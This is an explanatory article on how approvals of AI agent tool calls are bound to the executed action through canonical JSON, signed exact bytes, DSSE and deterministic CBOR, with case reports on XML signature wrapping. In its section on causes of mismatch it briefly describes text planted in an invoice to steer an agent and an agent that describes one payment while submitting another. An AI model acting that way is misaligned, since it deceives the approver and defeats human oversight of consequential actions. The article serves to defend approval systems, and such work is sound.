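# Canonicalization failures and the approval of AI agent actions

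## How an agent's action is written, approved and executed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending email, editing files or moving money. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and supplies the arguments. An ordinary program then runs the function. Some actions are expensive or irreversible, so many products wait for a person or a second program to allow that particular call before running it. This is *action-level approval*, and it is common. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

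An approval protects something only if the action that runs is the one the approver allowed. The two can differ because computers can write the same data in several ways, and several programs read the data, display it or write it out again between the model and the system that executes the action, such as a bank. *Canonicalization* is the conversion of data with several possible written forms into one agreed form, so that programs can compare data reliably. It fails when a program skips the conversion or when two programs convert differently, so that programs treat different actions as the same or one action as two.

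### From request to tool call

A small firm owes its paper supplier 1,250 euros, and an employee asks the firm's agent to pay the invoice. The agent opens the invoice, finds the amount and the account, and writes this call:

```
{"name": "pay_invoice",
 "arguments": {"amount": 1250, "currency": "EUR",
               "recipient": "ACC-2041", "invoice": "INV-118"}}
```

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides tool calling into five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools, the model returns a call, the application runs its own code with the call's arguments, the application sends back the output, and the model writes a final answer or another call. The action itself, such as a payment, happens in the third step, outside the model. The arguments arrive as JSON text, which the application must parse before its code can use them.

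The employee's request contained no account number; the agent supplied it. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent usually turns a request into an internal goal, the goal into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and these into a concrete operation, which may differ materially from the request. They conclude that an approval system should judge that final operation, a "fully materialized" candidate that already includes every parameter affecting execution. The call above is such a candidate, but "Pay the paper supplier" is not.

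A schema lists a tool's arguments and their types, which limits what the model can write. In OpenAI's strict mode, the schema must forbid extra properties and mark every field as required, so a call to `pay_invoice` cannot omit the currency or include a fifth argument. The schema does not guarantee that ACC-2041 belongs to the supplier, or control what later programs do with the call.

### Parsing and the policy check

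Writing structured data as a sequence of bytes is *serialization*. The call above uses JSON, the text format that Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines for this purpose. A program that reads the bytes back into structured data is a *parser*. JSON leaves the writer a good deal of freedom: the members of an object have no order, spaces and line breaks between the parts are insignificant, and a writer may replace any character in a string with an escape code. The following text therefore requests the same payment:

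```
{"arguments":{"invoice":"INV-118","recipient":"ACC-2041",
"currency":"EUR","amount":1250},"name":"pay_invoice"}
```

A parser extracts the same tool name and four arguments from both texts, but a program that compares the texts byte by byte finds that they do not match.

After the call is parsed, a policy program decides whether to run it, refuse it or ask a person to approve it. *Tool Approvals*, in the documentation for the agent-building library AI SDK, gives the example of a payment tool that takes an amount and a recipient. The example's rule refuses payments requested by anyone but an administrator, sends amounts above 1,000 to a person for approval and allows smaller ones. Under this rule, the invoice payment would need a person's approval.

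Larger systems run more checks before asking for approval. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a production work-order system with 85 tools, 20 of which require approval. The system validates the arguments against the schema, checks the permissions of the agent's role, checks that the object (such as a store) is within the agent's scope, and computes a risk level that rises when, for instance, an action affects more than ten entities or cannot be undone. It then decides whether to suspend the call for approval.

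The program that checks a call and the program that executes it may read different copies of it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. In the sample request in Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the current version, the tool's name appears twice, once in an HTTP header and once in the JSON body. A gateway or load balancer can use the header to handle the request without parsing the body, but the server executes the body. A gateway could therefore apply its policy to one tool name while the server runs another. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization*, the proposal that introduced these headers, closes this gap by requiring any server that processes the body to reject a request whose header and body disagree. It also forbids intermediaries from treating header values as trusted input for security decisions.

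### Display, approval and execution

The employee now has to see the payment. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny tool calls and that the client show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. If the agent writes the text on the screen, the employee approves the agent's description, which may not match the call. *Trusted rendering* means showing the approver text that trusted code computed from the action. For the invoice, the text might read "Pay 1,250.00 EUR to ACC-2041 for invoice INV-118". In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent can still add an explanation, but it appears only in a box marked untrusted.

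When the employee presses the button, the system has to record what that allows, and products differ in what they record. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), LangChain's interrupt function, ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of mcp-guardian ask for approval at each tool call but tie that approval to the abstract tool, not the literal command. A record that held only "`pay_invoice`: allowed" would allow a payment of any amount to any account.

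To tie the approval to one payment, the system needs a short and exact way to refer to that payment. A *digest* is a short fingerprint of a byte sequence, computed with a cryptographic hash function. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012), published by the US standards institute NIST, explains that a digest is used to detect whether a message has changed since the digest was generated. According to the standard, this works because it is infeasible to find two different messages with the same digest, and because any change to a message will very probably change its digest.

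Even harmless changes alter the digest. An extra space changes it just as an extra zero on the amount does, and the two JSON texts above have different digests although they request the same payment. Programs that compare digests therefore first put the data into *canonical form*, the single agreed way of writing it. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, explains that the scheme is needed because hashing and signing are reliably repeatable only when the data is in an invariant format. Sender and receiver can still exchange JSON in any layout, provided that both compute the digest over the canonical version.

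Anyone can compute a digest, so a digest alone is not evidence of who approved the payment. A *digital signature* provides that evidence. The holder of a private key computes the signature from some bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check it against those bytes. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, a passkey on the user's phone signs a value that commits to the digest of the action.

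AI SDK offers a simpler alternative to a signature, an HMAC, which uses the same secret to create and check a code. The code covers the tool name, the call identifier and the arguments, and changing any of them invalidates the approval. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also produce one, so it is not proof to anyone outside the system, but it is enough for a server to recognize its own approval requests. The feature is optional, but in the library's standard chat pattern the server rebuilds the conversation from messages the client sends, so without the secret a client could supply an approval that no person gave.

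Either kind of signature covers bytes and does not record what the employee saw, so the display and the signature need separate safeguards. As Kodathala and colleagues point out, the phone's authenticator signs a value without displaying it, so the employee sees whatever the web page shows.

The call can also change between approval and execution, which may happen later and in a different process. Pan and Hou's system saves the complete call in a snapshot before it asks for approval and resumes from that snapshot afterwards, to prevent what they call parameter drift. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway also executes its own stored copy, and it runs nothing if the agent resubmits the call with arguments that give a different digest. AI SDK reconstructs the input from the conversation history, checks that it matches the approved input, and never replaces the approved input with a different value.

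### Four versions of the action

By the time the supplier has its money, the payment has existed in four versions.

| Version | What it is | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The tool call as the model wrote it | JSON text with an amount, currency, account and invoice number |
| Displayed | What the approver's screen shows | "Pay 1,250.00 EUR to ACC-2041 for invoice INV-118" |
| Approved | The data that the approval covers | The canonical call, with its digest and a signature |
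| Executed | What the payment program carries out | A transfer of 1,250 euros to ACC-2041 |

The proposed version often differs from the other versions for legitimate reasons. Pan and Hou's tools accept descriptions such as "downtown branch" and look up the matching store, and the snapshot sent for approval contains the store they found. Similarly, a payment tool might accept the supplier's name and look up the account. This is harmless as long as the lookup happens before the approval and the employee sees the result.

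An approval of bytes *b* is sound only if the checker and the executor both read from *b* the same action that the approver sees. Two programs can read the same bytes differently. Bray recommends that the names within a JSON object be unique, and describes what happens otherwise as unpredictable. Many parsers keep only the last of the repeated entries, some report an error, and some return them all. When a name is repeated, a checker and an executor with different parsers could therefore disagree about the payment, even though they hold the same bytes with the same valid signature. Such a case is called a *parser differential*.

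Kodathala and colleagues give the condition a formal shape. They write a tool call as *q* = (tool, args, ctx), where the context ctx includes the user, the session and the time. A canonicalization function turns the call into a descriptor of its effect, and a hash function H turns the canonical JSON text of the descriptor into a digest:

Δ = Canon(*q*),  *h* = H(JCS(Δ))

The agent's free-text explanation is never part of the descriptor Δ. *Effect binding* requires any descriptor Δ′ executed under an approval to have the digest in that approval, and the user's signature to commit to that digest. *Trusted rendering* requires trusted code to compute everything on the card from Δ, except the one box marked untrusted, and distinct descriptors to give distinct cards.

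Together these properties rule out a substitution. Suppose Δ′ executes under an approval for Δ. Their digests are equal, and since finding two texts with the same digest is infeasible, their canonical texts are equal too. Equal canonical texts represent the same descriptor, so the executed descriptor is the one the card was made from. Cryptography does not guarantee that the descriptor determines the payment. That requires Canon to keep every detail that matters to the effect and the executor to act on exactly those details. If the descriptor left out the currency, every digest and signature check would pass, but the same approval could cover two different payments.

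Current agent software often fails to meet the condition. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight cases, and in four of them another party or component could still change what executes after approval. An action that meets the condition can still be unwise. An employee can approve a bad payment that the card displays accurately, and circumstances can change after approval, for instance if a stored payee's name comes to refer to another account.

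### Needless refusals and shared forms

A canonical form should give two written calls the same digest exactly when they request the same action. It can fail by giving the same digest to calls that request different actions, or different digests to calls that request the same action.

Two encodings of one action may get different digests. If the approval service writes the amount as 1250 and the payment service writes it as 1250.0, with no common rule for numbers, the digests differ and the payment service refuses an invoice that nobody altered. To avoid such refusals, the Model Context Protocol has a rule that servers compare integer values in headers and bodies as numbers, so that 42.0 and 42 count as equal. Bray describes the equivalent problem with text, where a program that compares strings without first converting their escape codes may treat two equal names as different. Needless refusals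 cause delay and irritation. They are also indirectly dangerous, because people who meet many of them have a reason to loosen the comparison.

A comparison that is too loose is unsafe because it lets two different actions share one approved form. This can happen when the form omits the currency or the server a tool comes from. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's name only has to be unique within its own server, so a client that collects tools from several servers may hold two with the same name. An approval record with only the tool's name and arguments would cover a call to either. MCP advises clients to tell them apart, for example with a prefix that identifies the server, and cautions against relying on the name a server gives itself, because another server may use it too. Capital letters pose a similar problem. HTTP ignores case in header names but JSON is case-sensitive, so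 MCP requires the header names that a tool assigns to its parameters to be unique even when case is ignored. Otherwise two parameters could end up in one header.

A needless refusal is also easier to notice than a wrong approval, because the payment does not go through and someone complains. When two different payments share an approved form, the digest matches, the signature verifies and the log looks normal. If a designer is unsure whether two forms mean the same thing, it is therefore safer to treat them as different and to *fail closed*, which means refusing the action whenever a check meets an error or an ambiguity.

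### Causes of a mismatch

A mismatch may be accidental, as when a library update changes how a program writes numbers or two teams choose parsers that treat repeated names differently. An outsider may also cause one by planting text in a document the agent reads, such as the invoice, to change what the agent proposes or how it describes the payment. A compromised intermediary, such as a proxy or the store that holds pending approvals, can pass on an altered call. The agent itself may also describe one payment and submit another.

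Published specifications often address several of these causes with one rule. Under Model Context Protocol, clients should show tool inputs to the user to prevent "malicious or accidental" data leaks. The protocol's rule on headers and bodies is likewise meant to prevent both security vulnerabilities and error conditions. The specification adds that either a language model or a malicious client may influence the header values.

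The same repairs can address all four causes because they depend only on whether two actions match. If a faulty library, a proxy or the agent changes the amount after approval, the executor computes a different digest and refuses the action. If the approval card is built from the canonical call, a false description cannot replace the true account number, regardless of who prompted the description.

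The causes differ in how strong a repair they need. A plain digest stored beside the call is enough to catch an accidental change, but it will not stop an intermediary that can rewrite both the call and the digest. To guard against that, the approval needs a signature made with a key that the intermediary does not hold. The code that renders the card and compares the digests also has to run where neither the agent nor the intermediary can alter it, which is why Kodathala and colleagues put it on a separate host. These measures also handle accidental changes.

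Planted text can also lead the agent to propose a payment to the wrong account from the outset. The same account can then appear in the display, the approval and the execution, which leaves effect binding nothing to correct. The employee can catch the error by comparing the account number on the card, which is the one the payment will use, with the supplier's.

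## What the specifications guarantee: canonical JSON and signing exact bytes

A digest or signature covers bytes, so an approval system has to decide which bytes represent a given payment call. It can convert the call to canonical form every time it computes or checks a digest, or it can keep the bytes it first signed and pass exactly those to the executor. Both approaches have published specifications, and engineers disagree about which is safer.

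### Canonical JSON, step by step

Kodathala and colleagues use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) for their digests. It was published in 2020 as RFC 8785. RFCs are the numbered documents that define most internet protocols, but this one is informational, so it is not a candidate for an internet standard. Rundgren and colleagues built JCS on the rules that web browsers already follow when they write JSON, so developers can add it to existing tools.

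The scheme first restricts its input to I-JSON ("Internet JSON"), a subset of JSON that Bray (2015) defined in *RFC 7493* to make receiving programs behave predictably. I-JSON text is valid Unicode, and no object repeats a name. Numbers should not exceed the range or precision of *double precision*, the 64-bit format that JavaScript uses for ordinary numbers. Receivers may reject input that is not I-JSON, and Bray notes that a security protocol can require them not to trust it.

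Suppose a program wants the canonical form of this object, a shortened version of the invoice payment with a memo added:

```
{ "recipient": "ACC-2041",
  "amount": 1250.00,
  "currency": "\u0045UR",
  "memo": "B\u00fcro" }
```

The canonicalizer writes no spaces or line breaks between the parts. It also gives every value one fixed form. In strings, each character appears as itself, except for quotation marks, backslashes and control characters such as the line break, which have prescribed escape codes. The codes `\u0045` and `\u00fc` therefore become E and ü. Numbers follow JavaScript's rule, which drops needless zeros and prescribes when to use an exponent, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. Minus zero becomes 0. The object now reads:

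```
{"recipient":"ACC-2041","amount":1250,"currency":"EUR","memo":"Büro"}
```

Next, the canonicalizer sorts the members by name. It does the same inside every nested object, but leaves the elements of arrays in their original order:

```
{"amount":1250,"currency":"EUR","memo":"Büro","recipient":"ACC-2041"}
```

Finally, it encodes the text in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode as bytes. The 69 characters become 70 bytes, because ü takes two. A program can then hash or sign those bytes.

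Two programs that follow these steps will agree on the invoice whatever layout each received, and the needless refusal over 1250 and 1250.0 no longer occurs. The sorting rule is easy to get wrong because it compares names in UTF-16, the encoding that JavaScript and Java use for strings, which orders some characters differently from UTF-8. The test data from Rundgren and colleagues includes an emoji and a Hebrew letter whose order differs between the two encodings. A program that sorted by UTF-8 would compute a different digest for an object with both names. Rundgren and colleagues note that names outside the basic Latin characters are rare in practice, so a faulty canonicalizer could run for a long time before anyone noticed.

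### Integers that round to their neighbors

Double precision stores a number with 53 significant binary digits, enough for every integer up to 2⁵³ (9007199254740992). Just above that, the format can hold only even integers. 9007199254740993 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 9007199254740992.

A parser that stores numbers as double-precision floats rounds 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992 before the canonicalizer runs. The call then has the same canonical text and digest as an otherwise identical call that contained 9007199254740992 from the start. If the integer identifies an account or an order, an approval for one also covers the other. Some languages read such integers exactly, so a program elsewhere in the system may still act on the original number.

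Bray sets the limit for exact integers at 9007199254740991, one below 2⁵³, because 9007199254740993 rounds to 9007199254740992, and a receiver holding the latter cannot tell which of the two the sender wrote. Rundgren and colleagues advise staying within the same range, but add that an application's use of a number does not affect the algorithm. Their scheme must stop with an error on invalid Unicode and on values such as infinity, but it has no such rule for a number that loses digits. Their own example rounds 333333333.33333329 to 333333333.3333333 and continues. Large integers can lose digits too. The number 2⁶⁸ is 295147905179352825856, but its canonical form is 295147905179352830000.

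Both RFCs therefore recommend writing long or very precise numbers as strings. Rundgren and colleagues go further in an appendix and require strings for any number without a natural place in JSON's number type. They also expect that monetary amounts would not use this kind of number, because storing decimal amounts as binary fractions can round them. Canonicalization leaves strings unchanged, so "9007199254740993" and "9007199254740992" have different digests.

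Strings, however, allow the same amount to be written in several ways. JCS reduces the numbers 1250.00 and 1250 to one form, but treats the strings "1250.00" and "1250" as different. The designers of a payment tool therefore have to choose one form, for instance by requiring exactly two decimals, and reject the rest. Converting strings to other types before canonicalization can also change the digest. Rundgren and colleagues show a parser that turns strings into native integers and dates as it reads them. When the program writes the object out again, "055" has become "55" and a time has gained three zeros for the milliseconds, so the digest no longer matches. They recommend keeping the original string for canonicalization and converting a copy for the application to use.

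### What canonical JSON leaves open

JCS settles how to write a set of names and values. It has nothing to do with what a payment program makes of them.

Units are the simplest case. The member `"amount":1250` has the same canonical form whether the payment program treats it as euros or cents. If the approval card shows 1,250 euros and the program treats the amount as cents, the supplier receives 12.50 euros even though every digest matches.

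JSON has no default values of its own, so any defaults come from the program that executes the call. If a payment program assumes euros when a call names no currency, a call without a currency and a call with `"currency":"EUR"` request the same payment but have different digests. This mismatch only causes a refusal. It is worse if someone changes the program's default currency after an employee has approved a call that names none, because the call then requests a different payment while its bytes, and therefore its digest, stay the same.

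A third gap is that JCS leaves strings unchanged and does not apply Unicode normalization, which would merge different code point sequences for the same visible character. Two payee names that look identical on the card can therefore produce different digests, and the employee cannot see which one the digest covers.

Rundgren and colleagues do require checks that catch part of this. Before a program acts on signed data, it must:

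1. parse the JSON and verify that it is valid I-JSON;
2. verify the data against the conventions of the system that uses it, which includes finding the signature;
3. verify the signature.

If any check fails, the program must abort. The first check needs more than an ordinary JSON parser, because many parsers accept repeated names without reporting them. Rules about units, required members and the format of amounts belong in the second check, but each system's developers have to write those rules themselves.

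The signature usually travels inside the object it protects, so the signer and verifier also need a convention for excluding it from the signed bytes. Rundgren and colleagues suggest that the verifier save the signature, remove the member that held it, canonicalize the rest and check the signature against the result. Yoti's *Signature Validation*, a guide to checking the company's identity reports, has the verifier replace the signature with an empty string instead. Both methods work, but they produce different bytes, so a verifier that used the wrong one would reject every genuine report.

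### JSON Web Signature

The alternative is to treat the message as a fixed sequence of bytes and never rebuild it. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *RFC 7515*, defined JSON Web Signature (JWS), the most familiar format of this kind. Despite its name, it can protect any bytes, including an image or a malformed file. A JWS has a header, a payload and a signature. The header is a small JSON object that identifies the signature algorithm, and the payload is the message. The signer computes the signature over this text:

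BASE64URL(header) || "." || BASE64URL(payload)

The two bars mean that the parts follow one another directly. Base64url writes arbitrary bytes with letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. It never uses a period, so the period can only mark the end of the header. The encoded text also has no spaces or line breaks, so software that tidies them up in transit doesn't change the message.

The example header in the JWS RFC contains a line break followed by a space. Jones and colleagues list every byte of the header because platforms represent line breaks differently, and a different line break would produce a different signature. JWS preserves such differences, which canonicalization would remove, and the verifier checks the signature against the bytes it received.

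A program that doesn't check the signature against the exact bytes that were signed can reject a genuine signature. The bug report *JWS payload is re-encoded when verifying the signature* describes a library that decoded the payload and encoded it again before checking the signature. More than one base64url text can decode to the same bytes, but the library always encoded those bytes as the same text, so it could reject a signature made over a different one. The proposed fix was to keep the encoded text as it arrived.

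JWS requires unique names in its own header but not in the payload, which may not even be JSON. A valid JWS can therefore carry a payment call that two parsers read differently. The format also allows an *unprotected header*, which the signature does not cover, so an executor must not take an account number or anything else of consequence from it. A signature also remains valid after use, so one approval could pay the same invoice twice. Jones and colleagues suggest that applications prevent this by putting a unique identifier in the signed message and checking that they have not already acted on it.

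Some users found the encoding a burden, especially for large payloads. Jones's *JSON Web Signature (JWS) Unencoded Payload Option* therefore defines a variant that signs the payload without encoding it. The header is still encoded, so the first period still marks where the header ends.

### DSSE and length-prefixed encoding

DSSE, the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, grew out of in-toto, a framework that records and verifies the steps in building software. In-toto's older signature format canonicalized JSON. *ITE-5 has been merged as draft* (Torres Arias, 2021) announced that the project was separating the signature format from its main specification, and by August of that year the replacement had its present name and a version 1.0. Google Summer of Code's *in-toto*, which describes a student project to build the new format into the framework, explains the change by saying that canonicalization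 "should be avoided for security reasons".

According to the project's introduction to DSSE, its designers considered plain signatures too fragile and the older in-toto format too dependent on JSON and canonicalization. They rejected JWS because it had too many insecure implementations and features. DSSE omits canonicalization to reduce the *attack surface*, the amount of code that an attacker can try to exploit. It also signs the message's type together with its content.

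When a program signs two values joined together, different pairs can produce the same signed text. If it joins a type and a body directly, the type "ab" with the body "c" gives "abc", and so does the type "a" with the body "bc", so a signature on one pair is also valid for the other. Putting a space between them doesn't fix this if the parts can contain spaces, because "a b" followed by "c" gives the same text as "a" followed by "b c".

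The protocol specification, DSSE (2024), solves this by writing the length of each part in front of it. The signature covers the result of a function called PAE, for "pre-authentication encoding", where SP is a space and LEN is the length in bytes, written as a decimal number without leading zeros:

PAE(type, body) = "DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type + SP + LEN(body) + SP + body

The two pairs now give different texts:

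```
type "ab", body "c":    DSSEv1 2 ab 1 c
type "a",  body "bc":   DSSEv1 1 a 2 bc
```

Two different pairs of type and body can never produce the same text, because a program can read each text back in only one way. It skips the fixed opening and reads digits up to the next space, which give the length of the type. It then takes exactly that many bytes as the type, so a space or digit inside the type doesn't affect where the type ends. After one more space, it reads the second length and the body in the same way.

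For the small payment object above, the signer would sign the following, with the line break added here for display:

```
DSSEv1 36 application/vnd.example.payment+json 70
{"amount":1250,"currency":"EUR","memo":"Büro","recipient":"ACC-2041"}
```

The body happens to be canonical, but DSSE would accept any other layout and sign that.

The type matters when one key signs several kinds of message. Suppose a firm's approval key signs both payments and refund requests, and each is a JSON object with an amount and an account. Without a type, a signed refund request would also pass as a signed payment. Sandstorm's *Is that ASCII or protobuf* (2015) describes the general danger and advises restricting each key to one purpose and one exact format. For example, it advises against converting a key for signing email into one for logging in to servers, although both may use the same mathematics. DSSE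 instead records the purpose in the type and signs it with the message. Its specification advises against generic types such as `application/json` because two applications may interpret the same JSON object differently.

This protection depends on converting the text to bytes correctly. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-48758*, an entry in a vulnerability database, describes a flaw in sigstore-js, a JavaScript library for Sigstore, whose software-signing format uses DSSE. DSSE prescribes UTF-8 for the type, but the library used an ASCII conversion that gave some different characters the same byte. Someone could therefore change the type after signing without invalidating the signature. The formula was sound, but one line prepared its input incorrectly. Version 3.2.1 fixed the error, which the entry rates 5.4 out of 10 for severity. Signing exact bytes therefore removes canonicalization but leaves an encoding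 step, which can fail in the same way by giving two different messages the same bytes.

### Deterministic CBOR

CBOR is a binary counterpart to JSON, common in small devices and security protocols. Like JSON, it allows several encodings of the same data. The draft standard *CBOR Serialization and Determinism* (Lundblade, 2026) gives the array [1, 2] as an example. An encoder can put the array's length first, using three bytes in total, or mark its end with a special byte, using four. *Deterministic* CBOR allows only one encoding, with each number in its shortest form, lengths given in advance and map entries sorted.

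CBOR distinguishes integers from fractional numbers, so it can hold 9007199254740993 exactly. However, *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025) states that the core CBOR standard leaves some decisions to each application, which has made it harder for general-purpose libraries to offer deterministic encoding as a simple option.

According to Lundblade's draft, a protocol must require deterministic encoding if each party constructs and serializes the data itself before hashing or signing it. If the sender transmits the exact bytes it signed, the receiver can check those, and the draft describes deterministic encoding as not commonly needed for signatures. The same rule applies equally well to JSON.

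### The case for each approach

The table compares pairs of payment calls under the two approaches. It assumes that the JCS program reads numbers in double precision.

| Difference between the two calls | JCS digest | Digest of the exact bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing or order of members | Same | Different |
| 1250 and 1250.0 as numbers | Same | Different |
| 9007199254740993 and 9007199254740992 as numbers | Same | Different |
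| The same two integers as strings | Different | Different |
| "1250.00" and "1250" as strings | Different | Different |
| Currency missing, and currency "EUR" | Different | Different |

Rundgren and colleagues' main argument for canonicalization is that a signed JSON object remains a JSON object. Developers can read it in a log or search it in a database without decoding it, and their documentation can show messages as they are. This has some value for an approval system, since people may have to find out months later what an employee approved. *JWS/CT* (2022), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, tried to combine the tools of both approaches by placing signatures inside readable JSON.

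Signatures over canonical JSON also remain valid when software parses a message and writes it out again, which many systems do without anyone having planned for it. When Sentry, a service that reports software errors, changed the program that writes its JSON, customers could no longer verify the signatures on its notifications. Sentry's *Webhook signature verification fails* records that the company traced the failures to the new serializer and went back to the old one. The data had the same meaning as before, and with a shared canonical form, the signatures would still have verified after a change of layout. Agent software is open to the same problem because the original bytes may no longer exist when AI SDK rebuilds a call's input from the conversation history.

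Bormann (2021), in *Plain text JSON digital signatures*, argued against signing canonical JSON in an IETF mailing list exchange with Erdtman, one of the designers of JCS. He pointed out that the signature covers a local copy of the data, not the data in transit. A program has decoded that copy, altered it slightly to remove the signature and put it through "a rather complicated engine", and each of these operations has to work identically at both ends. Erdtman had argued that canonical JSON was far simpler than canonical XML, which had once defeated him, and that he had never needed anything outside I-JSON. Bormann agreed that it was simpler, except for numbers. But he thought much of the trouble with XML signatures had come from confusion over which part of the data a signature covered, and a simpler canonical form does not resolve that.

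There is little evidence here of actual harm from canonical JSON. After the security firm X41 audited in-toto in February 2023, the project opened an issue on its specification titled "JSON parsing differences can make the same signature verify for different payloads". Critics of canonicalization fear exactly this. But the auditors classed the finding as informational, and in-toto's *Security Audit '23* (2023) describes such findings as not relevant to the framework's security.

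Canonicalization can also detect when the executor's parser reads the same bytes differently from the approver's, an advantage that neither side of that exchange mentioned. A signature over exact bytes misses such differences because the executor checks it before parsing. If the executor instead parses the call, canonicalizes the resulting object and compares digests, a different amount from its parser would change the canonical text and the executor would refuse the call. The check still misses whatever the canonicalizer discards, such as the last digit of a long integer, which is a strong reason to write such integers as strings.

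Most approval systems can use Lundblade's rule to choose between signing exact bytes and using canonical JSON. If the gateway can store the approved bytes and hand them to the executor, signing those bytes involves fewer operations that can go wrong. If components between the gateway and the executor rebuild the call, the system needs a canonical form and the checks that Rundgren and colleagues require.

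### The executor has to read the signed bytes

A valid signature on exact bytes protects a payment only if the executor reads the payment details from those bytes. For example, an approval service might store the signed call for 1,250 euros and also copy the amount and account into separate database columns. The executor verifies the signature but then reads the payment details from the columns. If a fault or an intruder has changed the account in its column, the signature is still valid and the money goes to the wrong account.

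Under DSSE's specification, the verifier decodes the envelope, checks the signature and rejects any type it does not support before it parses the payload. The application must receive the same payload whose signature the verifier checked. A program must not extract the payload from the envelope again after verification, because the envelope is usually JSON itself and a second parser might find a different payload in it. The envelope may also contain a hint about which key to use. The signature does not cover this hint, so programs may use it to narrow the search for a key but not for any security decision.

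Even when the right bytes arrive, the policy check and the payment code may parse them differently (a parser differential). If both run in one program, the program can avoid this by parsing the body once and using the resulting object for both.

With canonical JSON, the executor must also run the same object from which it computed the canonical text, because a matching digest for one copy of a call is no evidence about another copy.

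## Case reports: XML signature wrapping

For more than twenty years, programs that use XML signatures have verified one part of a message and then acted on another. This failure is called *signature wrapping*, and it has let outsiders run commands on other people's cloud servers and log in under other people's names. None of the cases below involves an AI agent, but the signed messages served as approvals, because a server that found a valid signature went on to start a machine or open an account.

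### How an XML signature works

XML is a text format that stores data in named *elements*, which may have attributes and contain text or other elements. JWS and DSSE sign a whole sequence of bytes, but an XML signature can cover a single element, and both the element and the signature can be in many places in the document. Signing a single element is useful when several companies add to the same document in turn, because the signature stays valid when other parts of the document change.

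Suppose a firm signs a payment element inside a larger message. The signing program does the following:

1. It gives the payment element an identifier, such as "p1".
2. It converts the element to canonical form and computes a digest of the result.
3. It writes the identifier and the digest into a block named SignedInfo.
4. It converts SignedInfo to canonical form, signs the result and stores the signature next to the block.

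Canonical XML is the XML counterpart of JCS, which canonicalizes JSON. It standardizes details such as attribute order and character encoding so that equivalent copies of an element produce the same bytes.

The key therefore signs a digest of the payment and never the payment itself. Let E be the element that the identifier leads to, S the SignedInfo block, h the digest written in S, and σ the signature. With C for canonicalization, H for the hash function and pk for the signer's public key, the verifier checks that

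H(C(E)) = h  and  Verify(pk, C(S), σ) = true

If someone changes the amount in E, the digest no longer matches h. If they also replace h, they have changed S, and σ no longer verifies. The argument works only if h comes from the same block S that the signature covers.

In login systems, the signature usually sits inside the element it protects. A digest cannot cover itself, so the verifier removes the signature before hashing the element. The verifier must therefore parse and edit the document before it can check whether the document is trustworthy. GitHub, which checks about a million signed login messages per business day, traces many of the flaws in such systems to this circularity.

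### How a program verifies one element and uses another

Neither equation includes the position of E. The verifier looks for the identifier "p1" and accepts the element wherever it finds it. The payment program usually ignores identifiers and reads the payment from its normal place near the top of the message. In a genuine message, both programs find the same element.

Now suppose an attacker moves the signed payment to a part of the message that the payment program never reads, and puts a different payment where the program looks. The verifier finds "p1", unchanged, and returns "true". The payment program reads the substituted payment and sends the money to the wrong account. The name "wrapping" comes from the extra element that often surrounds the relocated original.

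The verifier returns only true or false, so the payment program has no way to determine which element was verified. The signature is genuine and the canonicalization is correct.

### The first descriptions

McIntosh and Austel named the failure in *XML Signature Element Wrapping Attacks and Countermeasures* (2005). The two IBM researchers had run into it in 2004, when an industry body's working group asked them how best to sign one element of a message. They found that XML signatures, as web services typically used them, protect an element's name, attributes and value but not its position. They mention a similar attack that Cédric Fournet presented in May 2005, and later researchers also credit a 2004 paper by Bhargavan, Fournet and Gordon.

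Their main example is a service that sells stock quotes. An outsider takes a customer's signed request, moves the signed part elsewhere in the message, and requests a quote for a different stock, which is charged to the customer. If the element is mandatory, the fix is simple. The service must require that the signed element be in the exact place where the application will read it.

Optional elements are harder to protect. A request may include a separately signed element with the reply address. If an attacker moves that element to where the service doesn't look for it, the service acts as though the customer gave no address and replies by the default route. Every element the service does read still has a valid signature. If a payment format had a separately signed, optional expiry date, an attacker could move the date in the same way and turn a temporary approval into one that never expires.

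McIntosh and Austel proposed that the sender refer to optional elements by their full path in the document, so that a moved element would fail the digest check. They then found messages in which a path was ambiguous because two headers could have the same name. They had no fix for the general form of that problem, or for signed elements that had been reordered.

Other researchers tried to prevent wrapping attacks by recording the signed element's surroundings inside the message. Gajek, Liao and Schwenk constructed counterexamples to this defense in 2007. They traced the original flaw to a verifier that checks parts of a document and then returns a single true or false for the whole.

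### Cloud control interfaces, 2011

Customers of Amazon's EC2 service could start and stop their rented machines by sending signed XML messages. Somorovsky, Heiderich and colleagues (2011), in *All Your Clouds are Belong to us*, found that EC2 verified one message body and executed another. An outsider with a single signed request, even a harmless status query, could run any operation in the customer's account. Developers seeking help had posted such requests on Amazon's support forums, where a first search turned up about 20.

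The researchers could not see Amazon's code, so they sent messages with different kinds of errors and compared the replies. They inferred at least four separate modules from the order and style of the error messages. One module read the operation and apparently stopped at the first body it found. The module that verified the signature apparently used a different kind of parser, which kept the last element with a given identifier. The successful attacks are consistent with this inferred design.

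Amazon's interface already checked that the executed body and the signed body had the same identifier, but it accepted messages containing two bodies with the same identifier. After the first report, Amazon rejected messages with duplicate timestamps in the security header. The researchers got past this check by rearranging the same elements, because the fix had removed only one of the differences in how the modules processed messages.

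They also found that EC2 accepted messages with no signature at all. The verification module checked a signature if there was one, but did not reject a message that lacked one. Another module then identified the customer from a certificate in the message, without confirming that a signature had been checked. Because certificates are public, an outsider could impersonate a customer without an old signed request. A verifier that failed closed would have rejected these messages.

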